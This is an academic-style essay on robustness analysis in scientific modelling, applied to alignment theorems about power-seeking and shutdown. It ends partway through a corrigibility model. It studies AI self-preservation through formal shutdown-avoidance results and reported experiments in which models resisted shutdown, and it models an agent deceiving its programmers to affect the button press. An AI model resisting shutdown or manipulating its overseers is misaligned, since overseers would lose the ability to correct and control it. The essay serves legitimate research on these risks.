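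Even when an assumption's role is clear, there is more than one way to change it. Fuller argues that tractability assumptions don't all raise the same worry. Ecologists treat populations as continuous quantities for convenience, although animals come in whole numbers, so the correction is obvious. But there may be no single best formula for how fast predators catch prey. If a best replacement exists, the modeller should use it, which is de-idealization. Otherwise the modeller can try several false alternatives and check whether they give the same result, which is what Levins had in mind. Somebody can measure the lamp's reliability, but nobody has the correct formula for a trained policy, so it makes sense to test an optimal-policy theorem with several quite different replacements for the optimality assumption.

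### Assumptions that won't change separately

All of this depends on being able to change one assumption and leave the rest alone. Lisciandra (2017), in *Robustness Analysis and Tractability in Modeling*, doubts that this is possible in many of the cases that matter. It is possible in Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, whose parts are easy to swap. Krugman's iceberg assumption, that transport always costs the same fraction of the price, is harder to replace because it keeps consumers' sensitivity to price constant, and the rest of the model relies on that. More traditional formulas for transport costs don't fit into the same equations.

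The predator-prey models have a similar problem, because Weisberg and Reisman's simulation changed much more than the assumption of continuous populations. Lisciandra argues that if the simulation agrees with the equations, that doesn't show what the original assumption contributed.

O'Loughlin (2022), in *Model robustness in economics*, replies that the modeller should keep a component of the model, such as the cost of distance, while varying the mathematics that expresses it. Krugman's model gives some support to both sides. Economists did replace the iceberg formula, but they changed the formula for tastes along with it. Since industry still concentrated, they could conclude that the result depends on neither of the old formulas, though the new ones might have produced it through a different mechanism. If the result had failed, they couldn't have said which change was responsible. Changing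 several assumptions together is therefore more informative when the conclusion survives than when it fails.

Alignment theorists meet this difficulty when they drop the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. No single utility function can represent incomplete preferences, so the usual definition of an optimal policy no longer applies. The theorist needs a new rule for how the agent chooses, and if the conclusion changes, the cause might be the incomplete preferences or the new rule. Testing several rules on the same incomplete preferences would help separate the two.

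### Do models split into true and false parts?

Rice's deeper objection is that many models have no set of accurate assumptions that could support the claim by themselves. In Rice's view, robustness analysis assumes three things: that the real system divides into features that matter and features that don't, that the model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, and that the accurate parts match the features that matter. Rice doesn't challenge the first but argues that the other two often fail.

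One of Rice's examples is the Hardy–Weinberg formula in genetics. If a gene has two variants, making up 60% and 40% of the copies in a population, the formula predicts that 36% of individuals have two copies of the more common variant, 16% have two of the rarer one and 48% have one of each. The derivation assumes an infinite population that mates at random, with no selection, mutation or migration. These assumptions distort factors that affect real populations, and the mathematics doesn't work without them. Much of alignment theory seems to be in the same position. If we remove expected utility from a theorem about expected-utility maximizers, we have to build another model before we can get a more accurate theorem.

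Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answer a related criticism by pointing out that it is unreasonable to require a model to eliminate all its false assumptions, since no model ever does. They also note that biologists use Hardy–Weinberg as a baseline for studying the influences it leaves out. Economists do the same with the theorem that ideal markets are efficient. Frank Hahn, who helped to develop the mathematics behind it, took it to imply that real markets are not efficient. A theorem that ideal agents accept shutdown could similarly give engineers a list of conditions to check when a real agent refuses.

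Physics offers a more constructive reply. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, had criticized the idea that modellers can simply reverse their simplifications. Modellers often start from something simple and never had a full description to go back to, and this is certainly true of anyone modelling a language-model agent. Luo and Chua accept the criticism but think that de-idealization can ask for less. It is enough to show that a model is close to a more realistic one, in the respects that matter for some purpose. The more realistic model can have idealizations of its own. (A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how the arms and legs swing, and useless for studying facial expressions.)

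The ideal gas law is a test case, because Rice uses it too. The law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of n moles of gas, and it assumes that molecules take up no space and exert no forces on each other. Rice asks what the law would look like without its idealizations, and thinks that there is no real answer. Luo and Chua point to the van der Waals equation:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

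Here a measures the attraction between molecules, and b measures the space they take up. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law. For a mole of nitrogen at 300 kelvin, the two equations differ by less than 0.1% in 25 litres and by about 8% in a tenth of a litre. The comparison shows where the ideal law is safe to use, although the van der Waals equation still treats molecules as hard spheres.

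This doesn't refute Rice, since it doesn't pick out a part of the ideal gas law that is accurate by itself. But a tester often doesn't need such a part, and can record that a conclusion holds if it reappears in a more realistic model. Rice's objection matters more when the tester also claims that one particular assumption is responsible for the conclusion. Rice suggests that a distorted model can still explain a system if both respond alike to the same changes, even for different reasons. We would need experiments to find out whether AI agents and idealized models of them respond alike.

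Luo and Chua concede that some idealizations are too entangled to correct one by one. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. Many physicists suspected that the symmetry produced them. Nobody could settle this by gradually making the models less symmetrical, because the equations were too hard. In 1965 Roger Penrose used different mathematics to prove that singularities form under much more general conditions. His proof also defined a singularity differently, as a place where the path of a particle or light ray ends. Luo and Chua think the two definitions are close enough for the proof to count as a de-idealization, though they admit that the definitions don't always coincide. An alignment theorist who moves from optimal agents to trained ones may have to redefine "power-seeking" in a similar way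 and then argue that the new definition still covers what people were worried about.

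## Is agreement among false models a reason to believe a result?

Orzack and Sober (1993) argued in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that false models can't establish a truth by agreeing, contrary to what Levins's slogan about independent lies suggests. If a theorist knows that at least one model is true, they can conclude that whatever all the models imply is true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, a shared conclusion may also be false, and the agreement is no evidence either way. Developing this argument, Weisberg adds that theorists turn to robustness analysis because all their models are idealized, so the method seems to fail in the cases where they need it.

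Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation shows the problem. In the original, people look only at their immediate neighbors. Houkes and colleagues consider versions in which people can see further, and suppose that some result holds however far they see. We can expect that result in a real city if one of these versions describes the city correctly. But if all of them leave out something important, such as the price of housing, their agreement doesn't give us a reason to expect the result there.

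### How independent are the lies?

Levins called the models "independent", which suggests that they can support each other like witnesses who have never met. Orzack and Sober objected that competing models can't be logically independent, because the truth of one rules out the others. For example, a population can't both mate at random and prefer similar partners. The models aren't statistically independent either, because Levins's method requires them to share a biological assumption. That assumption may be why one model gives the result, so finding the result in one model makes it more likely that the next will give it too.

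Wimsatt set a weaker requirement, that each model's chance of misleading us be independent of the others'. Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) that models often fail this requirement too. Two predator-prey models may differ in one assumption and share all the others, including the unrealistic one that prey can't hide or learn.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three models has a 20% chance of misleading us. If those chances were independent, all three would mislead us at once only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if 15 of the 20 percentage points come from an assumption that all three models share, they will all mislead us about 15% of the time, and adding more models with the same assumption won't bring that below 15%.

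### Evidence from outside the analysis

Levins replied that he had never meant to do without observation, which helps modellers choose the core assumptions and later test the predictions. Weisberg refined this reply. He accepts that agreement among an arbitrary set of models proves nothing, but points out that a robust theorem is only a conditional linking the common structure to the robust property. The evidence for this conditional comes from *low-level confirmation*, his term for evidence that a certain kind of mathematics can represent a certain kind of system.

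For example, a biologist who has watched a population grow logistically for 20 generations takes a risk in predicting that it will keep doing so. The biologist takes much less risk in predicting that *if* it does, the logistic equation will give the right numbers. Ecologists are similarly confident that differential equations can represent predators and prey, so when they prove that one feature of the equations leads to another, they can expect real populations with the first feature to show the second. They still have to find out whether a given population has the first feature and whether anything else interferes.

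Alignment theorists have less low-level confirmation. A single utility ranking has successfully predicted language models' choices between pairs of options, which is some evidence that utilities can represent such choices. But it is little evidence about whether utilities can represent what an agent does over a week of unsupervised work.

Houkes and Vaesen doubt Weisberg's further suggestion that if a varied enough set of models shares a structure, the real system probably has it too. Their counterexample comes from research on technology, where some researchers use Lotka–Volterra-type equations to describe how one product displaces another, as ballpoint pens displaced fountain pens. In Saviotti and Mani's simulations with these equations, technologies disappeared at least as fast as new ones arrived when competition was intense. The result held for a range of growth rates and interaction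 strengths.

Now suppose that phone models do disappear quickly. A model in which consumers learn from each other might also explain this, so it would be premature to conclude that competition is the cause. Every simulation assumed competition, so their agreement can't be evidence for it. Houkes and Vaesen conclude that "robustness analysis cannot confirm its own constraints". Similarly, proving that a result holds for every possible reward doesn't show that trained systems maximize a reward.

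### Assumptions that nobody varies

The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that robustness analysis can help scientists discover hypotheses but not confirm them. Some false assumptions always remain, and a result may be robust only because everyone in the field uses the same framework.

One of their examples is the revenue equivalence theorem, which says that under certain conditions different types of auction bring in the same revenue on average. Suppose two people bid for a painting, and each values it at some amount between $0 and $900, with every amount equally likely. If the winner pays their own bid, each does best to bid half of what the painting is worth to them. The higher of the two values is $600 on average, so the seller gets $300 on average. If the winner pays the loser's bid instead, each does best to bid their full value. The lower value is $300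 on average, so the seller again gets $300 on average. The theorem covers other types of auction too, but it fails without the assumption that one person's value reveals nothing about the other's. That assumption is often false, for instance when both bidders are trying to estimate the painting's resale price.

Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that this is not a counterexample to their view. Economists know that the theorem depends on this assumption and that the assumption is often false, so its robustness in other respects gives them no reason to trust it. On their account, robustness analysis removes specific suspicions. If a result holds under two different tractability assumptions, it probably isn't an artefact of either, but this should make us more confident in it only if the substantive assumptions are reasonably realistic.

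Kuorikoski and colleagues require less independence between models than their critics do. Krugman's "iceberg" formula, in which part of a shipment melts away in transit, and a linear formula both make transport cost more over longer distances, which is realistic. The two count as independent if there is no prior reason to think that their unrealistic parts push the result the same way. Kuorikoski and colleagues hope that rivalry helps, because economists have an incentive to show that their rivals' results are fragile, but concede that if a field never questions its core assumptions, no amount of robustness analysis will bring it closer to the truth. Alignment theory faces this problem wherever its results all assume an agent that maximizes expected utility.

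### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach drops the requirement that tests be independent. On his account, a new test is useful if it can rule out an explanation that the earlier tests did not, even if it resembles them in every other way.

His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. The cause might have been the unusual shape of that plant's pollen, so Brown tried other plants. It might have been some force found only in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals. The jiggling continued each time. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and by the early twentieth century the best remaining explanation was that the liquid's own molecules were moving. Many of these experiments were nearly identical, but each ruled out a different explanation.

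Bayes' rule shows why this works for models too. Suppose we think a theorem is equally likely to depend on the structure the models share or on the assumption that the agent never makes mistakes. We build a model in which the agent does make mistakes. We expect the result to reappear with 95% probability if it depends on the shared structure, and with 10% probability if it depends on the assumption. If it reappears, the probability that it depends on the shared structure rises from 50% to about 90% (0.95/1.05). Changing an assumption that nobody suspected would have left that probability at 50%.

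Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026), defends a similar idea against a recent objection by McLoone, Orzack and Sober. They argue that whether a conclusion follows from some assumptions is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would already know it and would learn nothing from another derivation. Lehtinen replies that real modellers aren't perfect reasoners. They can seriously suspect that a proof needs some false assumption, and they learn something when the proof works without it. How much they learn depends on how strong the suspicion was.

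But both explanations in the Bayesian example are about why the *theorem* holds. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account has a problem when we want to know whether the result holds in the world. Molecular motion explains why Brown saw the grains move, but a treatment's success in real patients explains its success in a computer model only if we also assume that the model is a reliable guide to patients. When two models contradict each other on something relevant, at most one of them can be reliable for the right reasons, so their reliability can't explain why they agree.

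Harris compares the models to people questioned about a murder. In Room A, exactly one person saw it and the others can only guess or lie. As more people name the same suspect without colluding, the detective should become more confident, because the witness is more likely to be among them. In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer. After hearing from one person, the detective learns nothing by asking the rest.

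Room A is a probabilistic version of the case that Orzack and Sober allowed, in which at least one model is true. It suggests that agreement can be evidence about the world if the theorist has tried most of the plausible alternatives. That is realistic when there are only a few alternatives, such as three candidate rules for what an agent does when it can't rank its options. It is much less realistic when the alternatives include everything that a training process might produce.

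Weisberg's three predator-prey models shouldn't count as three pieces of evidence. Räz's general proof covers all three, which makes them special cases of one model, so anyone who knows the proof knows in advance that they will agree about the balance point. Weisberg and Reisman's simulation of individual animals is a better candidate for independent evidence, though they adjusted it until both species survived.

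### Can scientists talk to each other too much?

Kevin Zollman's result about scientific communities looked robust and then failed. In his model, scientists choose between two theories or treatments, gather data on the one they prefer, and share the data with their neighbors in a network. He found that a community with fewer connections can be more likely to settle on the better option, although it takes longer.

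A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose that an old drug cures half of all patients, and that a new one cures either 60% or 40%. It cures 60%, but nobody knows this. Ten doctors each start with odds of 5 to 4 that the new drug is better, so they all prescribe it. The probability that a patient isn't cured is 0.4 if the new drug cures 60% and 0.6 if it cures 40%. A doctor who hears of one failure should therefore multiply the odds by 2/3, which makes them 5 to 6, and go back to the old drug. If the first patient isn't cured and all ten doctors hear about it straight away, all ten switch. Nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake, because prescribing the old drug produces no evidence about the new one. If only two doctors hear about the failure, the other eight keep prescribing the new drug.

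Houkes and colleagues report that the finding agrees with several models outside Zollman's framework, in which scientists search a landscape of possible solutions. But in 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the numbers in Zollman's model and found that the benefit appears only when learning is hard, that is, when the community is small, each study produces little data and the two options are almost equally good. They warned against using the result to recommend that real scientists communicate less. A year later, Borg's group failed to reproduce the result in a model of scientists exchanging arguments.

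Frey and Šešelja (2020) changed another assumption by giving Zollman's scientists some inertia, so that they don't drop a theory as soon as its rival looks better. In the example above, inertia could have the same effect as poor communication, because doctors who persist after one failure keep collecting data. Whether real scientists are this stubborn probably varies between fields, and we can only find out by observing them.

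Agreement between two types of model had therefore made the result seem more general than it was, and varying a few numbers in the original model revealed this. This didn't refute the mechanism. A small group working on a hard problem with little data may still do better if its members don't share everything at once.

### What a pass and a fail mean for systems that don't exist yet

If an alignment theorem passes a robustness test, its conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption that researchers changed, at least within the range they tried. This answers a critic who thinks the conclusion holds only because of that assumption. It doesn't show that any AI system has the structure the models share. Researchers can look for that structure in an existing system, but for a future system they can only say that if developers build it with that structure, they should expect the theorem's conclusion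 to hold for it.

There can still be indirect evidence for such a claim. Nobody can observe the climate of 2100 either, but Lehtinen explains how evidence about the past can support a forecast. Climate models that include rising carbon dioxide reproduce the warming of about 1°C so far, and versions without it typically don't. This past record also supports the forecast of future warming if the forecast depends on the same parts of the models, and robustness analysis helps to show that it does. An alignment theorist could likewise look for a second prediction that follows from the same core assumptions but concerns agents people can already test. Lehtinen warns that this kind of support is incremental and may never be very strong.

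A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one in one respect, because a single counterexample refutes a general claim whether or not the models are independent. But if the tester replaced an assumption with a less realistic one, we may learn nothing about real systems from the failure.

What a failed robustness test means in practice depends on whether the theorem was reassuring or worrying. Suppose the theorem is that a certain kind of robot will accept being switched off, and it fails once the robot's beliefs are slightly wrong. Developers then can't rely on it for any real robot. If the theorem were instead that the robot will *resist* being switched off, the same failure would remove one reason to worry but wouldn't give developers a reason to think the robot is safe.

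## Do power-seeking theorems hold for agents that are trained and not optimal?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have argued that agents with very different goals would want some of the same things, because staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized part of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proving that in many simple environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. No trained AI system has an optimal policy, however. Two later papers address whether the result holds without one.

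### The original theorem

The model has a finite set of states and rules for moving between them. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The power of a state is how much reward an optimal agent could collect from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can choose which of two states to stay in forever, its power is 2/3, the average of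 the larger of two such numbers. Power in this sense is choice over one's own future and needn't involve control over anybody else.

To say what "most" reward functions favor, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with all the others that assign the same numbers to different states. Suppose the warehouse robot can end up permanently switched off, at the charging dock or in the loading bay. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0:

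| Off | Dock | Bay | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Dock |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Dock |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Bay |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Bay |

Two thirds of the orderings favor avoiding shutdown. The proof is that if being off has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the dock's makes the dock best, and swapping it with the bay's makes the bay best. Each reward function that favors shutdown therefore corresponds to two that don't.

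The swap works because of a symmetry in the environment. The larger set of options has to *contain a copy* of the smaller one, meaning that exchanging the labels of some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. This condition is hard to meet when agents discount the future, because the routes to each outcome have to match as well. Turner and colleagues therefore prove their main shutdown result for agents that care only about their average reward over unlimited time, which depends on where they end up and not on how they get there.

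An action that leads to a state with more power can be less likely to be optimal, so the theorem isn't true by definition. In one of the paper's small environments, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with a power of 2/3, but northeast is optimal with probability 2/3 because the state to the north is a detour for most goals.

### Dropping optimality

A robot that always picks the *worst* outcome also avoids shutdown in four of the six cases above, and a robot that picks an outcome at random avoids it two thirds of the time. Any rule based only on the rewards, not the labels, picks each outcome equally often on average across the six cases, so the count doesn't depend on choosing well.

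*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) identifies the property that matters as *retargetability*. A decision procedure takes some setting as input, such as a reward function. It is retargetable away from shutdown if, whenever a setting makes it choose shutdown, some rearrangement of the numbers in that setting makes it choose something else. If n such rearrangements each give a different setting, then at least n times as many settings lead to the alternatives as lead to shutdown. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many did.

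The property provably holds for any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, and for a simple learner that tries actions, estimates their rewards, and picks the action that looks best. It fails for a procedure that chooses shutdown whatever its settings.

Turner and Tadepalli's work fits Weisberg's four steps of robustness analysis well, though they didn't call it that. They found a result shared by very dissimilar agents, identified the common structure behind it, interpreted that structure as a feature of training, and listed cases where the link fails. They conclude that the result doesn't need optimality, and the proof supports this. As with Räz's general proof about predators and prey, the individual procedures are special cases of one theorem, so listing more of them would add little evidence.

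Some kinds of mistake do matter. Suppose the robot freezes 30% of the time when it tries to go to the dock or the bay, and is switched off whenever it freezes. Under four of the six reward orderings, the robot still stays on more often than not, so the theorem holds. But averaged over all six, it now ends up off 53% of the time.

The larger limitation is that choosing an outcome at random is very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. In one of their examples, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the early deep-learning algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no rearrangement of the rewards could send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores more widely can be retargeted. If it stays in the first room to get a key, swapping the number of points awarded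 for the key with the number awarded for a sword can make it go for the sword instead. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since developers want algorithms that can learn any task. This would explain why weak agents don't seek power, but stronger agents still might.

The definition of power also changes when the agent isn't optimal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two states. The first leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. The second leads to three, but reaching two of them requires picking the right action out of an astronomically large number. With random rewards between 0 and 1 and an unlimited horizon, the second state has a power of 3/4 for an optimal agent but only about 1/2 for a realistic agent that will never find the right actions. The first state has a power of 2/3 for both, so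 the optimal agent has more power in the second state and the realistic agent has more in the first.

### Goals learned in training

An agent can also learn a goal that differs from the reward its developers used. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end required the same behavior in training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

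Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. They assume the agent learns one of these at random, all equally likely. They then consider a new situation where the agent can shut down or carry on, and can reach only states it never visited in training. Swapping the rewards of these states gives another goal that fits the training equally well, so the swapping argument applies again.

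In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can keep returning to some other states. The result depends on how many of these states have discounted visits that add up to more than one. At a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, a state where the agent can stay for good meets this condition if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. If n states meet the condition, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favor avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine.

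Krakovna and Kramar drop the assumption that the agent's goal is its training reward, but still assume that it pursues its learned goal optimally. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem suggests that an imperfect agent would often behave similarly, but neither paper derives a result for agents that pursue learned goals imperfectly.

They also assume that no reward is negative. They list this among the assumptions they would like to see relaxed, but it is essential. Suppose that the three warehouse outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, that the robot receives the reward for being off only once, and that it can go straight to the dock or the bay and collect the reward there at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying somewhere forever is worth ten times its reward. Staying on is therefore worth at least 10 and shutting down at most 3, so the robot avoids shutdown under all six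 orderings. If the rewards are instead −1, −2 and −3, staying on is worth at most −10 and shutting down at least −3, so the robot shuts down under all six.

The verdict "reverses" comes from applying the test to Krakovna and Kramar's model, and they don't give it themselves. It doesn't apply to the original theorem, where an agent that is off keeps receiving the reward for being off forever, and subtracting the same amount from every reward changes nothing. But developers often use negative rewards, for example by penalizing an agent for every step it takes so that it finishes quickly. Whether the agent then learns a goal that gives running a negative reward depends on training, and can't be determined from the theorem.

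### Spherical cows

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in an online exchange with Turner that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study, because in a realistic environment an optimal policy would be impossibly complex and require infinite computation. He compared it to a cheat sheet rather than a skill, though the two can look alike in very simple cases.

Turner compared this objection to complaining that real cows aren't spheres when someone models a spherical cow rolling downhill. Turner thought it was better to start with the sphere and then ask which differences matter. Ngo replied that the model also gave the cow infinite weight, so it actually predicted that the cow would swallow the hill rather than roll down it.

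In the philosophers' terms, Turner defended the optimal policy as a Galilean idealization, a simplification to correct later, while Ngo denied that any series of corrections could turn it into a model of a real agent. Turner's best argument was that we can predict some things about a strong player without knowing the perfect move. Nobody knows how Garry Kasparov will open a game, but he won't let an amateur checkmate him in two moves. If staying on serves most goals better, a capable agent can notice this without being optimal. This seems right for agents that plan toward a goal. But Ngo also suggested that training might mostly produce agents that follow rules, and the argument doesn't apply to those.

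Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that he had made a serious error by not listening. He still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about goals that an agent represents internally and uses for planning. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on the theorems, likewise treats it as an open empirical question whether trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

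### Splitting shutdown into pieces

The power-seeking theorems treat shutdown as a single state. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces that state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move between freely but can never leave. Nothing happens there except harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the original theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it.

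Thorstad doesn't specify how many states Dreamland has, but four are enough for the warehouse robot. The robot can now end up in six states, four of them in Dreamland, so two thirds of the reward orderings send it there. When being off was a single state, two thirds of the orderings kept the robot out of that state. The warehouse manager can't use the robot whether it is in Dreamland or simply off.

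Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, developers can solve the shutdown problem by offering it to them. If a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much the same and value them alike, then we can predict little about its behavior by counting states, and this problem applies to the original theorem too. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer.

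Defenders can reply that rewards should attach to features of a state rather than to the state itself. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the reward depends only on the items the player holds. If the robot's reward depends only on whether it is off, at the dock or in the bay, then splitting "off" into four identical states still leaves three features, and the count returns to two thirds against shutdown.

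This blocks the simplest version of Dreamland, but researchers then have to specify which features trained agents care about. If "obeyed the manager" is one of them, the robot may get more reward from complying than from reaching either the dock or the bay. The list of features is a substantive assumption that researchers could justify only with evidence about trained agents.

### Are all goals equally likely?

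Even with a fixed list of outcomes, a result that holds for two thirds of reward orderings need not hold with two-thirds probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some orderings may be more likely than others, and add that designers usually try to specify a good reward. But they say it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values gives someone who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more orderings in which a crime ranks first, without making crime much more likely.

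The two sides disagree about whether the effect of training keeps up as the number of options grows. Suppose that training makes each goal that favors shutdown w times as likely as each goal that doesn't, and that there are n alternatives to shutdown. The probability that the agent accepts shutdown is then w/(w + n). If w is 10, the warehouse robot, which has two alternatives, accepts 83% of the time, but an agent with a thousand alternatives accepts only about 1% of the time. The theorems are therefore worrying if w stays fixed as n grows, and much less worrying if training teaches something general, such as "stop when asked", that applies however many options there are.

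Thorstad thinks training teaches general lessons. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) challenges Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely. On that assumption, a person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes has learned nothing about whether to steal an unattended albino snake. Modern AI systems don't work like this, because they learn features such as theft and danger and apply them to new cases. Thorstad accepts that shutdown requests might be too rare in current training for agents to learn from them, but that would be a different argument from the theorem's.

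The experiments that Thorstad reviews don't fit either extreme. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When they were instructed to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A much more strongly worded instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that telling three leading models *how* to comply eliminated the resistance.

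If each model had a fixed goal drawn at random, one sentence of instructions shouldn't change its behavior so much. But the models hadn't learned to accept shutdown by default either. They had an unfinished task, and nothing indicated that anyone wanted them to stop, so the results may reflect confusion about instructions more than a goal of staying on. All three models date from 2025, and the experiment involved no serious harm, so it is weak evidence about more capable agents with more at stake.

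### Power without counting states

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives defenders a way to avoid some of these problems. He drops the discounted rewards and uses decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to a finite number of outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities are random. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it, no assignment is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

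An agent has more power in Tarsney's simplest sense if it can bring about everything it could before and something else. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra options let it improve on *every* probability distribution it could achieve before, whatever its goal, it will almost certainly choose that position. These results compare sets of options directly, so we don't have to decide how many states shutdown consists of. They also cover survival if we assume a living agent can always do nothing, which would have the same effects as being switched off.

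This last assumption is doubtful when the agent has received a request to shut down. An agent that refuses can switch itself off later, but it can no longer bring about the outcome in which it obeyed. If some agents care about obeying, then staying on doesn't preserve every option, and Tarsney's simplest result doesn't apply.

Tarsney also has a weaker definition that allows rearranging the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. On this definition, a random agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less, but not always more likely. He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what random agents will choose, because which option gives an agent more power can depend on its goals. Suppose there are ten outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them and gives the other nine equal chances. Option B lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25% and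 gives the others about 8% each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers A, with an expected utility of 1 rather than 0.92. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers B, with 0.25 rather than 0.11.

The predictions are stronger for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless it already expects to do very well or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. Tarsney thinks the theorems may have little predictive value in a world where many agents and institutions hold each other in check.

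The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more skeptical. He objects, in a passage Tarsney quotes, that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, it is true but uninteresting that agents want it. Tarsney replies that the simple results still have consequences, because an agent that values a more powerful position may accept some risk to reach it. Gallow also finds that agents may tend to keep their options open, but according to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

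### How far is this from catastrophe?

A conditional result holds for agents that are trained and not optimal. Other things equal, such an agent will probably prefer to stay on if its training can be retargeted, the resulting goals are about equally likely, and staying on lets it reach more outcomes. The result still depends on the equal likelihood of goals and on some justified way of dividing up the outcomes.

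The conclusion also covers only whether the agent prefers to stay on, and a modest penalty for refusing shutdown can change that preference. In the earlier example with rewards of 10, 5 and 0, if refusing shutdown reduces the robot's reward by 6, shutdown becomes best under four of the six orderings. A one-time penalty could not have this effect in Turner and colleagues' main shutdown result, because the agent cares only about its average reward over unlimited time, which a single loss doesn't change. The unlimited horizon therefore supports the conclusion whenever resistance carries such a penalty, even though it looks like a mere convenience.

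The argument for catastrophe needs much more than a tendency to seek power. Thorstad points out that most people want money but few would rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things. Even an agent that seeks power might not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently, and might not accept the harm involved. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons will gather resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it, and they caution that their results don't show that superintelligent agents will seek power. One agent's gain in power also needn't be another's loss. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would each go along with anyone else's choice, so each has absolute power over the toppings.

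Defenders don't need certainty to justify precautions. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. He thinks it would be most useful to calculate how often such an agent would seek power when its chance of success was limited and failure would be very bad for it. That calculation requires a well-supported assumption about which goals training produces, and the theorems don't supply one.

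## Does making an agent indifferent to shutdown survive small errors?

If many goals give an agent a reason to stay on, designers can try to set its payoffs so that it loses nothing by being switched off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies a simple version of this idea. The paper calls an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such an agent should shut down when somebody presses its shutdown button, and should neither prevent nor cause the press. It should build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise do its normal task.

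The model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent sees whether they pressed it and acts again. A normal utility function U_N scores the outcome if they don't press the button, and a shutdown function U_S scores it if they do. The programmers want the button because they don't fully trust U_N.

### Balancing the two payoffs

Suppose that normal operation is worth 100 to the agent, that shutting down after a press is worth c, and that the programmers will leave the button alone with probability 0.5. The agent can also manipulate them, for example by deceiving them, which moves that probability up or down by 0.4. Manipulation reduces the value of normal operation by 1. The agent's options are worth:

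- 0.5 × 100 + 0.5c if it doesn't interfere
- 0.9 × 99 + 0.1c if it makes a press less likely
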